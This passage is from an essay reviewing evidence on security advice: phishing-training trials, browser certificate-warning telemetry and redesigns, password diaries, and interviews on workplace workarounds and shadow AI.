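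A passkey replaces the password, so its lasting burden is small as long as signing in is no slower than typing a password. If setup takes 90 seconds, or 75 cents' worth of time, preventing 4% of the $19 average annual loss would cover it. Passkeys probably offer more benefit for the effort than any other security advice, but someone who loses the only device with the passkey on it has to recover the account. Setting up passkeys on all 25 of a typical user's accounts would also take about 38 minutes, worth nearly as much as that loss, so it makes sense to start with email and the bank.

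### Phishing training at a health system

Employers usually train staff against phishing through an annual online course and through embedded training, in which the employer sends fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks on the link sees a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied both methods among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

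The health system randomly assigned employees to five groups, and they received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw a training page, which was different for each of four groups, while the control group saw only an error message. The trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a much larger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

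One reason for the small effect is that staff usually didn't read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation, because employees who finished a plain page of advice did no better than those who didn't. But employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, so those who did were probably a more select group than those who finished a plain page.

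The annual course had no detectable effect. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. This is a weaker test than the randomised one because everybody had to take the course, so a benefit that lasted for years would not have shown up.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff time spent per prevented click. The trained groups received about 120,000 fake emails, so a difference of 1.7 percentage points means about 2,000 fewer clicks. The estimate below allows 30 seconds for each of their 15,332 training sessions, which is generous given how quickly people left. It also assumes ten seconds to read each fake email and half an hour for the annual course.

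| Time counted | Staff hours | Per prevented click |
|---|---|---|
| Training pages | 128 | 4 minutes |
| Training pages and fake emails | 460 | 14 minutes |
| Both, plus the annual course | 8,200 | 4 hours |

Ho and colleagues concluded that training like this is unlikely to justify the considerable time and effort it takes. That seems right for the annual course, which takes up nearly all the training hours and, as far as anyone can tell, prevented none of the clicks. The embedded training is harder to dismiss. Fourteen minutes of staff time is worth about $7. If employees receive as many real phishing emails as fake ones, the embedded training is worth their time whenever a real click costs the employer more than $7 on average, not counting the vendor's fee and the security team's work. It takes so little time largely because people close the page, and it leaves almost all of the risk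 in place.

### Other trials of phishing training

This calculation holds only if the 1.7 points are real, and other researchers have found that training has no benefit or even does harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave 12,049 employees of an American financial technology firm a lecture, with interactive exercises for half of them, and then sent each of them one fake email. Their control group had 462 people.

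| Trial | Trained staff who clicked | Untrained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (average of ten emails) | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Lain and colleagues | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Rozema and Davis | 10.5% | 9.8% |

Lain and colleagues suspected that the training page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

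The result from Rozema and Davis is less negative than their title. The study included so few untrained people that training could plausibly have changed clicks by anywhere from about 2 points fewer to 3.5 points more, a range that includes the benefit Ho and colleagues found. Training seemed to help against the most convincing emails but raise clicks on the easy-to-spot ones, though at most about 170 untrained employees could have received a convincing email.

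*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated phishing campaigns. Of those who clicked on one fake email and saw the training page, 20% clicked on the next one, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After allowing for them, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by training made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the page from that of clicking without consequences. But the increase largely disappeared when the page explained how to report suspicious emails or how phishers play on people's emotions.

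The most favourable result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, 2025), which tracked more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and reported that continuous training halved successful attacks within six months. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained comparison group, because changing the topic of the phishing emails from vacation policies to password resets could by itself cut clicks by far more than half.

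Reminders about phishing may work as well as training. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by Lain and others, embedded training led to slightly fewer clicks. But, as Ho and colleagues point out, it worked no better than an email that only warned of consequences for failing the next test. If training helps, it may not be because it teaches people which signs to look for. In *Phish Out of Water* (2026), Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues sent fake emails with 26 different giveaways to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Their preliminary results show no difference in clicking between types of giveaway.

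### Warnings on emails and a report button

Lain and colleagues had much better results with two measures that take employees only seconds. Employees who saw a short warning at the top of each fake email, saying that it looked suspicious, clicked 64% less often than those who saw no warning. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. The company put these warnings only on the fake emails, though, so employees never saw a false alarm. In everyday use, the warnings would also appear on some genuine emails, and people might learn to ignore them.

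The company also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, at least one would very probably report it within five minutes, early enough to block the email for many of the others. This is a best-shot defence in Varian's sense, because one alert colleague can protect many others. Reporting didn't decline over the 15 months, and software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 a day to check by hand.

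### Too much advice and too little evidence

No one has tested most security advice in trials like these, and there is a lot of it. One survey of security experts was titled "152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online". *How I Learned to be Secure* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek), a 2016 survey of 526 American adults, found that people most often rejected advice because it was inconvenient, as Herley would expect. But they rejected it almost as often because it contained too much marketing or because nothing bad had happened to them yet. People mostly judged password advice on its content. For updates, antivirus software and two-factor login, they more often relied on their trust in the source, which means many of them could not weigh the benefit.

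*Measuring Security Practices*, by DeKoven and colleagues, looked for that benefit in the traffic of 15,291 laptops and desktops on a university's residential network. Over six months in 2018, the campus security system flagged 4.5% of them as compromised. Few of the recommended habits were associated with a lower risk of compromise. Among Windows computers, 7% of those with antivirus software were compromised, compared with 4% of those without. Owners of compromised computers had also installed browser updates sooner than other owners.

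These figures don't show that antivirus software or updates do harm. Owners of compromised computers took an average of 18.9 days to update the Chrome browser before the attack and 14.2 days afterwards, so the attack seems to have led them to update faster. Compromised computers were used to visit more websites, and people who browse more may be both more exposed to attack and more likely to install protection. It is also unclear whether the bad habits cause compromises. Computers running Tor, a service that hides its users' identity, were compromised two to three and a half times as often as the rest, but DeKoven and colleagues could not tell whether Tor was the cause or just attracted people who take risks.

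A randomised trial would avoid these problems and would not need to be very large. If 4.5% of computers without automatic updates were compromised, and automatic updates halved that rate, a trial with about 1,000 computers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

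## Browser warnings: what millions of recorded decisions show

Browser makers can test security advice on a very large scale because their software records how people respond to warnings and can show different designs to randomly chosen users. These records are the best available check on Herley's claim that people had no reason to take certificate warnings seriously, since almost all were false alarms.

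### When continuing is the better bet

Suppose that one certificate warning in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and that a victim loses 10 hours sorting it out. Users who continue past a warning then lose 3.6 seconds on average. Turning back avoids that loss, but the user gives up whatever they went to the site to do. If that was worth two minutes to them, they give up about 33 times as much as they save.

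Let r be the share of warnings that are real, H the harm an attack does and V the value of the visit. Turning back is worthwhile only if

r·H > V

With H at 600 minutes and V at two, the balance tips when one warning in 300 is real.

Even if a browser catches every attack, most of its warnings can be false, because harmless connections vastly outnumber attacks. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier measurement that found a false warning rate of 1.54% on ten American university, research and government networks. Nobody knows how often attackers intercept connections, but if they intercepted one in a million on such networks, people would see 15,400 false warnings for every real one. For one warning in 300 to be real, attackers would have to intercept about one connection in 19,000.

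The result is different for people with more to lose. If an intercepted message could harm a dissident as much as losing 1,000 hours would, the expected loss from continuing would be six minutes at the same odds, and giving up a two-minute task would be sensible. Such attacks do happen. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) mentions Syrian internet users who saw certificate warnings when the country's telecoms ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and Chinese users who saw them during attacks on Google and GitHub. These cases became public after Herley wrote that he could find no evidence of a certificate warning saving anyone.

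### From the laboratory to real browsing

Early laboratory results suggested that people ignored most warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, review them. In one experiment, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings on the way. The click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed in order to continue, was:

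| Browser | Bank website | University library website |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Participants were slightly more careful on the bank's website, but which browser they used made a much bigger difference. Some asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox 3's warning too complicated to get past.

Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group and found click-through rates of 80% in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. But 46% of the participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task, and the researchers concluded that the setting had inflated the rates in both experiments. A 2007 study is consistent with this. Of its 57 participants, 53% clicked through a warning at a bank's website, but only 36% of those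 who used their own passwords did.

Akhawe and Felt studied users outside the laboratory through telemetry, the usage statistics that some people allow their browser to send to its maker. In May and June 2013 they recorded 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users could bypass.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
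| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to users of pre-release versions, while Chrome's figure comes from more than 16 million. Felt and most of the researchers behind the later studies worked for Google, so the evidence comes largely from the company that makes Chrome, though the results were often unflattering to it.

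People turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, so they don't ignore every warning. Both browsers based those warnings on Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites, which is very rarely wrong. People clicked through certificate warnings, which are usually false alarms, much more often. As the cost explanation predicts, people were more likely to heed the kind of warning that is usually right.

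The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because the warnings also looked different and appeared on different kinds of site, and someone who turns back from a malware warning seldom finds out whether it was right. Changes in the click-through rate for a single warning are more informative. The rate for Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. Akhawe and Felt thought this was because Chrome blocked an entire page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site, whereas Firefox removed only that part, without showing a warning. When a dangerous advertisement appeared on a well-known website, Chrome users saw a warning about a site they trusted, and some of them didn't believe it.

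Some users misjudged the risk. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Linux users may feel safe because they face less malware, but Linux doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake page.

### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

Chrome users were more than twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning, a gap of 37 percentage points. Part of the gap came from how Akhawe and Felt calculated click-through rates. They left out warnings that users could not bypass, which made up 20% of all certificate warnings in Chrome but only 1% in Firefox. Chrome showed such warnings for a built-in list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. If Chrome users would never have continued to those sites anyway, leaving out these warnings explains up to 15 points of the gap.

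By default, Firefox also stored exceptions permanently, so users who dismissed a site's warning didn't see it again. Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. In Firefox they see two warnings and dismiss one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome the same behaviour produces ten warnings and nine dismissals, a rate of 90%. Akhawe and Felt had no data on repeat visits, so they couldn't say how much of the gap this explained.

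In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to the normal warning or one of six experimental ones, and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days. A copy of Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by 12 points, from 67.9% to 56.1%. The real Firefox warning also had a confirmation box, which made about 15% of people change their minds and might account for another eight points. Design therefore explained between a third and a half of the gap between Chrome and Firefox.

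Most of the individual changes didn't help. The researchers added drawings of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's warning, on the theory that people behave better when a face is watching them, but the click-through rate stayed between 66.5% and 68.9%. An extra click didn't help much either, since 98% of those who clicked once in the Firefox-style warnings clicked again to continue. Apparently, most people had made up their minds before the first click, and a little more effort wasn't enough to change them.

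At their upper limits, the protected sites and the design together account for about 35 points of the 37-point gap, even without counting remembered exceptions. So Chrome users may not have been much more reckless than Firefox users.

### Turning back without understanding why

A redesign that Felt and colleagues tested in the summer of 2014 changed behaviour far more. Chrome's old warning used the language of certificates and displayed its two choices equally prominently. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence warning that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. A bright blue button led back to safety, while the link for continuing was in plain grey text, hidden until the user clicked "Advanced". The researchers tested the words and the layout separately in a field experiment with about 4,500 warnings in each group.

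| Version | Share of warnings that people heeded |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |

Google released the grey version to all Chrome users in August 2014. The share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% around the new year.

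Better understanding of the danger doesn't explain why people turned back. In an online survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker, up from 38% with the old text, but guessing would have produced 50%. When the warning was about Bank of America's website, only 18% said that a hacker might see their bank statements and nothing else. Most thought that everything listed in the question was at risk, including the documents on their own computers. They did realise that an attack was more worrying when paying bills than when watching films.

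The share of people who turned back nearly doubled, mostly because the layout changed. The chance of an attack and the harm it would do stayed the same, and continuing took only one more click. Both the old 70% click-through rate and the new, lower one are therefore weak evidence of whether users thought the warning was worth heeding.

Heeding more warnings may have left users worse off. Felt and colleagues recorded about 20 million warnings in the first weeks after the release, so a rise of 25 percentage points means about five million more abandoned visits. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that each visit was worth two minutes and one warning in 10,000 was real. Users would then have given up 168,000 hours to avoid about 500 attacks, which would have saved them 5,000 hours. With visits worth two minutes, the redesign would pass Herley's test only if at least one warning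 in 300 were real or each attack caused much more than 10 hours of harm.

The calculation leaves out a benefit to other people. A site that loses visitors to a warning has a reason to fix its certificate, which spares future visitors a false alarm. Google's researchers hoped for this effect, but they also worried that some people would not find the link to continue past the warning and would switch browsers. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists keeping users from switching as one of two business goals for a later redesign of the Firefox warning.

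### Repetition and lost credibility

Frequent false alarms can weaken a warning in two ways. People may learn that it is usually wrong and stop believing it. They may also stop noticing it because they have seen it so often, an effect called habituation, which can happen even if the warning is always right. Greater accuracy addresses disbelief, but habituation also calls for showing fewer warnings or varying their appearance.

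The most direct evidence of habituation comes from brain imaging. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them repeated security warnings. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) reports that participants' visual processing of a warning declined after one exposure and had dropped a great deal after 13. The experiment shows that attention fades, but not that people make bad decisions, because participants in a scanner have no website to reach and no password to lose.

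Users also report becoming desensitised to warnings. In a study of warnings about PDF downloads, 55 of 120 participants gave this as a reason for disregarding them. In a simulated phishing attack, one participant ignored a correct warning that would have stopped the attack because it resembled "warnings I see at work which I know to ignore".

Chrome's records from 2013 fit the same pattern. The most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, caused 56% of the warnings. People clicked through 82% of these, and half of the decisions took less than about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings. People clicked through 57% of those, and half of the decisions took up to 2.7 seconds. Habituation could explain the difference, but so could good judgement. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while a warning about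 an expired certificate surprises people who recently used the site without one.

Warnings can stay effective over time. In the four months after the 2014 release, the share of warnings that people heeded barely changed. Most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, which may be too few for them to become habituated.

Weinberger and Felt randomly varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to continue to a site before showing the warning again, from a single browsing session to three months, and recorded 1.6 million warnings. People heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the period, although the design was the same. Some of that difference probably arises because, when Chrome remembers decisions for longer, people who would have dismissed the same warning every day add fewer dismissals to the count, even if nobody pays more attention to the remaining warnings.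 Those people still benefit, because they get fewer needless interruptions.

Remembering a decision also weakens security. If the first warning was about a real attack, the attacker keeps access until the exception expires. Weinberger and Felt proposed a fixed time limit, and also that the browser forget the exception if it later receives a valid certificate from the same site. This helps someone who ignored a warning about a real attack in a café and then visited the site again from home. Chrome adopted the proposal.

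Akhawe and Felt advised designers to estimate how often a new warning would appear before introducing it. This is equally good advice for makers of AI agents that ask for permission.

### Removing the causes of false alarms

In slides on the redesign, Felt put "Warn only when under attack" at the top of a to-do list, ahead of getting users to understand or follow warnings. To get closer to that goal, Acer and colleagues analysed 361 million reports of certificate errors that Chrome users volunteered between April 2016 and March 2017. They could automatically identify a cause for almost two-thirds of the reported errors.

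| Cause of the warning | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or time on the user's device | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| Site failed to send all the linking certificates | 1.3% | 35.8% |
| Certificate issued for a different name | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| Certificate not traceable to a trusted organisation | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Device not set up for an office or school web filter | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Expired certificate | 4.2% | 2.7% |

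Acer and colleagues found that users' devices and networks caused more than half of the certificate errors. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed website operators. A device with the wrong date can treat a valid certificate as expired or not yet valid. Antivirus software also caused errors. A fault in Avast set off about 1.5 million certificate warnings a week until the company fixed it.

Website operators still caused many of the warnings. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose errors produced the most reports. People who want to pay their taxes can't switch to another site, so they learned to dismiss warnings where an attack would do serious harm. In an earlier survey of 755 web developers whose sites had certificate errors, two-thirds said they had knowingly left the errors in place, for reasons such as the price of a certificate or because they hadn't meant the public to use the address.

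Google fixed some of the causes in Chrome itself. On Android, Chrome began fetching missing linking certificates automatically, and the share of warnings caused by them fell from 36% to 3%. When Chrome detected a wrong clock, it replaced the certificate warning with a message that said the clock was wrong and how to fix it. Users changed the clock before leaving the message in 53% of those cases, compared with 3.9% when Chrome showed the ordinary warning.

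Acer and colleagues expected their fixes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. Removing a quarter of the false alarms would raise the share of real warnings from one in 10,000 to about one in 7,500. Raising it to one in 300 would require removing 97% of the false alarms. The fixes spared people many pointless interruptions, but they probably did not make the remaining warnings worth heeding for most visits.

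The error reports can't show how many warnings were caused by real attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. The absence of attacks from the reports is therefore no evidence that none happened.

### Asking before insecure connections

Certificate warnings can protect people only on sites that use HTTPS, and for years most page loads didn't use it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% by about 2020, when growth largely stopped.

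In 2015, browser makers could not simply warn people about every page without HTTPS, because the warnings would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. The following year, when more than half of page loads on desktop computers used HTTPS, the Chromium Blog (2016) pointed out that people don't see a missing "secure" icon as a warning, but also stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Chrome therefore introduced its warnings in stages. Starting with version 68, it labeled every page without HTTPS "not secure" in the address bar, as Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* announced.

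The label didn't interrupt users, but it was easy to miss and appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. It also never appeared when an insecure page immediately forwarded the visitor to a secure one, as many do. Herley had pointed out in 2009 that this unencrypted first request was dangerous.

In October 2026 Chrome closed most of this gap by asking users for permission before it makes an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). It tries HTTPS first and shows the warning only if that fails. To limit the number of warnings, Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which cannot easily get a trusted certificate. An attacker would usually have to be on the same local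 network to exploit connections to these addresses.

Google tested the change on a small percentage of users before making it the default. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Warnings were even rarer in the first results from the full release. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's figures that nearly 95% of desktop users see no such warning in a given week and less than 1% see three or more. Rates on phones are lower.

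These figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, but not how many of them turn back or how many attacks the warnings stop. As a rough calculation, suppose the average desktop user sees one warning every ten weeks and spends five seconds on it. Reading the warnings then takes 26 seconds a year, worth 22 cents at $30 an hour. If half of the warnings also make people abandon a harmless visit worth two minutes of their time, that costs another $2.60 a year. This suggests that people who obey false alarms bear most of the burden, so a low warning rate matters even more if the warning is persuasive.

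From 15 March 2027, Chrome will start showing a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on a type of issuer key called ECDSA P-256, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Google has contacted all the affected issuers, but if a site's operator misses the deadline, visitors will see the warning even if no one is attacking the connection.

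Chrome did something similar in early 2017, when it stopped accepting certificates that used an outdated method called SHA-1. These certificates caused 9.4% of the error reports in February and March. Their share fell to 2.7% by June.

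## Interviews at work: workarounds and unapproved tools

Chrome's records show how often people dismiss a warning, but not why. Researchers who study security at work have relied more on interviews, in which employees can explain which rules they broke and what they were trying to get done. Unlike Herley's web users, employees risk discipline from their employer for ignoring a rule, so they often look for a workaround, a way to get the work done that breaks or evades the rule.

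### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Compliance depended on its drawbacks and benefits for the employee, and on what the employee thought were its drawbacks and benefits for the organisation. From this the researchers developed the idea that each employee has a limited amount of effort to give to security. Every password, encrypted file and software update uses up some of it. Employees comply until they reach their limit, then start to evade the rules. According to the slides in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, perceived effort matters more than measurable effort.

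Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security a day. Logging in takes her seven minutes and encrypting files takes two. The company then asks her to spend two minutes phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details. That makes eleven minutes, so she skips the calls, although they would prevent much larger losses than the encryption does. Herley's 2009 test would be applied to the calls alone, regardless of what else the company asks of her. The compliance budget is closer to his later claim that users have no effort to spare.

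If people have a limited budget for compliance, adding a burden in one place should reduce compliance elsewhere, and removing one should increase it. A company could test this by abolishing forced password changes and seeing whether its staff became more careful about locking their screens. If they didn't, that would count against the budget and suggest that people judge each rule separately. The seventeen interviews can't settle the question because nobody changed the burden and observed the effect.

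The idea also explains nothing if the only sign that employees have reached their limit is that they break a rule. Beautement and colleagues thought organisations could move the limit by changing how employees see the burdens and benefits of complying. That makes the budget more useful to managers but harder to test, since a change in behaviour could mean that either the effort or the limit has changed. Employees in the trial by Lain and colleagues went on reporting suspicious emails for 15 months without slowing down. This fits the idea poorly, although pressing a button may take too little effort to matter.

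### A week of passwords

For *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, Inglesant and Sasse (2010) asked 32 staff at a university and a financial services firm to keep a diary of every password they used during a working week, and then interviewed them. The usable diaries contained 982 entries, or between six and seven per person per day. Both employers required passwords to include three of four character types, but their other rules differed.

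| | University | Financial firm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 or 8 characters | At least 6 characters |
| Forced change | Every 4 months | Every 90 days |
| New password | Not similar to the last 12 | Not identical to the last 9 |
| Staff who wrote down their main password | 9 of 15 | 0 of 17 |

The firm forced its staff to change passwords more often than the university did, yet none of them wrote down their main password. Inglesant and Sasse attribute this to the firm accepting a small change to the old password, while the university rejected anything that resembled an earlier one. A university employee said it had become so hard to make up and remember a new password "that I have to write it down".

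Twelve of the firm's 17 participants worked on its security team, so they were not typical employees. The other five were human resources administrators. If they had been as likely to write the password down as the university staff were, there would have been a 1% chance that none of them did. The difference is therefore probably real, though the two employers differed in more than their password rules.

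The firm's leniency was risky, because small changes to an old password are what Zhang and colleagues' program guessed so easily. At least three of the five administrators also had very weak passwords, such as an object on their desk followed by a number, and thought these passwords were secure or fairly secure.

Typing passwords was not the main burden at either employer. Unlocking a computer at the financial firm was the most common entry in the diaries, with 317 uses. Staff there didn't find this much of an interruption because they were usually coming back from a break. If each password takes five seconds to type, a day's worth takes about half a minute.

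Forgetting a password was far more disruptive than typing one. When the university's helpdesk reset a password, the change took up to two hours to reach every system, and many people couldn't work in the meantime. Two hours is about as long as an employee would spend typing passwords in a working year. One employee kept putting off a forced change for fear of being locked out. Herley multiplied a few seconds a day by millions of users, but a calculation like that can miss most of the burden if rare, long interruptions cause it.

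### Shadow security

Employees who break a security rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each at a multinational company. Many employees had replaced an official precaution with one of their own, which the researchers call shadow security. One employee without an encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards.

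| What employees described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Taking active steps to protect information | 108 |
| Security blocking their main task | 53 |
| Security slowing their work down | 47 |
| Using an unofficial method to get past a block | 43 |
| Writing down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| Using a colleague's account while waiting for access | 13 |
| Keeping files on a laptop because of connection problems | 12 |

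Employees commonly got blocked email attachments through by having the sender rename the file as a different type. They borrowed accounts because their own access was slow to arrive. One employee described a colleague who used other people's logins for about four months after joining and received his own access to the systems only when he was about to leave.

Precautions that employees devise themselves can be less secure than they seem. Deleting a file from a memory stick usually leaves the data recoverable, so anyone who finds the stick may be able to read it. Employees mostly learned what to do from their own teams, and the three managers in the study had received no security training. But team pressure sometimes worked well. One employee had learned to lock the screen because a colleague would otherwise turn the display upside down and swap the mouse buttons.

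The counts can't show how common each behaviour was, although Kirlappos and colleagues present them as an indication of it. The company advertised the study in its newsletter, its head of information security encouraged people to take part, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 who replied. These volunteers may have cared more about security than their colleagues did, or had more complaints about it. The interviewers asked about security policies in general and did not encourage people to confess to breaking them. Thirteen people mentioned borrowed accounts, but others may have used them and either not thought to mention it or preferred not to.

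The company's login records would be a better guide, since they could show, for example, how often one account was in use on two computers at once. To find out whether sharing accounts leads to breaches, the company would have to compare teams that share them with teams that don't. Employees can't answer this, because they may never hear that an intruder has used their login.

### Automatic log-off in hospitals

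Observing people at work avoids part of this problem, because researchers can see a password taped to a machine without anyone having to admit to it. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and drew on the views of 19 security experts and IT staff. They also shadowed clinicians and collected reports from medical discussion lists. They saw whole hospital units sharing a password taped to a device, and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. They call such workarounds the norm, but they don't report how many of the people or hospitals they studied used each one.

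Automatic log-off is a sensible rule that can go wrong. A hospital computer should end the session when the user walks away, so that a visitor can't read a patient's record or change it under the user's name.

The rule disrupts clinicians' work because they constantly move between patients and computers. One physician used a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes, and logging back in took a minute. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging back in, which implies nearly 90 logins.

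At one hospital, sensors detected whether anyone was at the computer, and clinicians put Styrofoam cups over them so that the session stayed open. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

When a session stays open, the next doctor to use the computer may not notice that it shows a colleague's patient. Koppel's earlier research documented doctors ordering medication for the wrong patient on computers that a colleague had left logged in. Automatic log-off guards against both this mistake and snooping visitors, but the cup defeats it, and the hospital may still believe that its computers log off.

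Clinicians would have less reason to use the cups if logging in were quicker. If the physician could log in with a five-second badge tap, 90 logins would take seven and a half minutes a day. The hospital could then keep the rule while the physician spent about a twelfth as much time logging in.

### Adaptation, bad design or carelessness

Carelessness doesn't explain workarounds like these very well. Pressing other people's space bars takes effort, and one employee Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed carried two laptops because neither allowed all the necessary tasks. But employees do misunderstand the risks. Training would probably have helped the administrators who thought their weak passwords were secure. The 108 people who said they protected information may also have been trying to look good, particularly since the head of security had endorsed the study.

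Workarounds can also be a rational response to how companies reward employees. An employee who follows a slow rule misses deadlines, while the company bears most of the loss from a breach. Breaking the rule may then be best for the employee but bad for everyone else. Inglesant and Sasse agreed with Herley that a weak password can be a reasonable choice for online shoppers, but not where a breach could expose student records.

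They also rejected the idea that strict rules cost an employer nothing, because employees lose working time to them. An employer bears both that lost time and the damage from breaches, so it has more reason than a bank or a browser maker to look for the effective rule that takes the least time. Yet Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations still didn't track how much effort security took, and security managers may have their own reasons for keeping a rule strict.

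Some employees had no real choice about working around the rules. At one large city hospital, a death certificate required the doctor's digital thumbprint, but the thumbprint reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs. That doctor signed all the certificates, whoever had treated the patient. At another hospital, nurses had to record to the minute when a patient entered the operating room, but their computer was two minutes away from it. On paper, they had written down a time two minutes ahead. The new system rejected future times, so they left themselves logged in, switched off the monitor and came back later to enter the time. Letting the system accept a time two minutes ahead would have helped, unlike more training.

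Bad design seems to be the best explanation for the hospital cases and the four-month wait for access. But the researchers were looking for conflicts between security and work, so they were likely to find many. Employees who break rules out of indifference may also be less inclined to volunteer for an interview about security.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Employees also get round restrictions by using their own tools. Shadow IT is software, devices or services that people use for work without the organisation's approval, such as a personal file-sharing account. Unapproved AI tools are called shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT after medical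 staff had entered patient data to write clinical reports.

The best available figures come from a survey led by Melbourne Business School with the consultancy KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

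The survey asked workers how often they intentionally used AI tools at work, and told them not to count AI that runs in the background, as in email filters. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), says that 58% used AI regularly, but that includes 27% who used it only every month or every few months. The other 31% used it weekly or daily.

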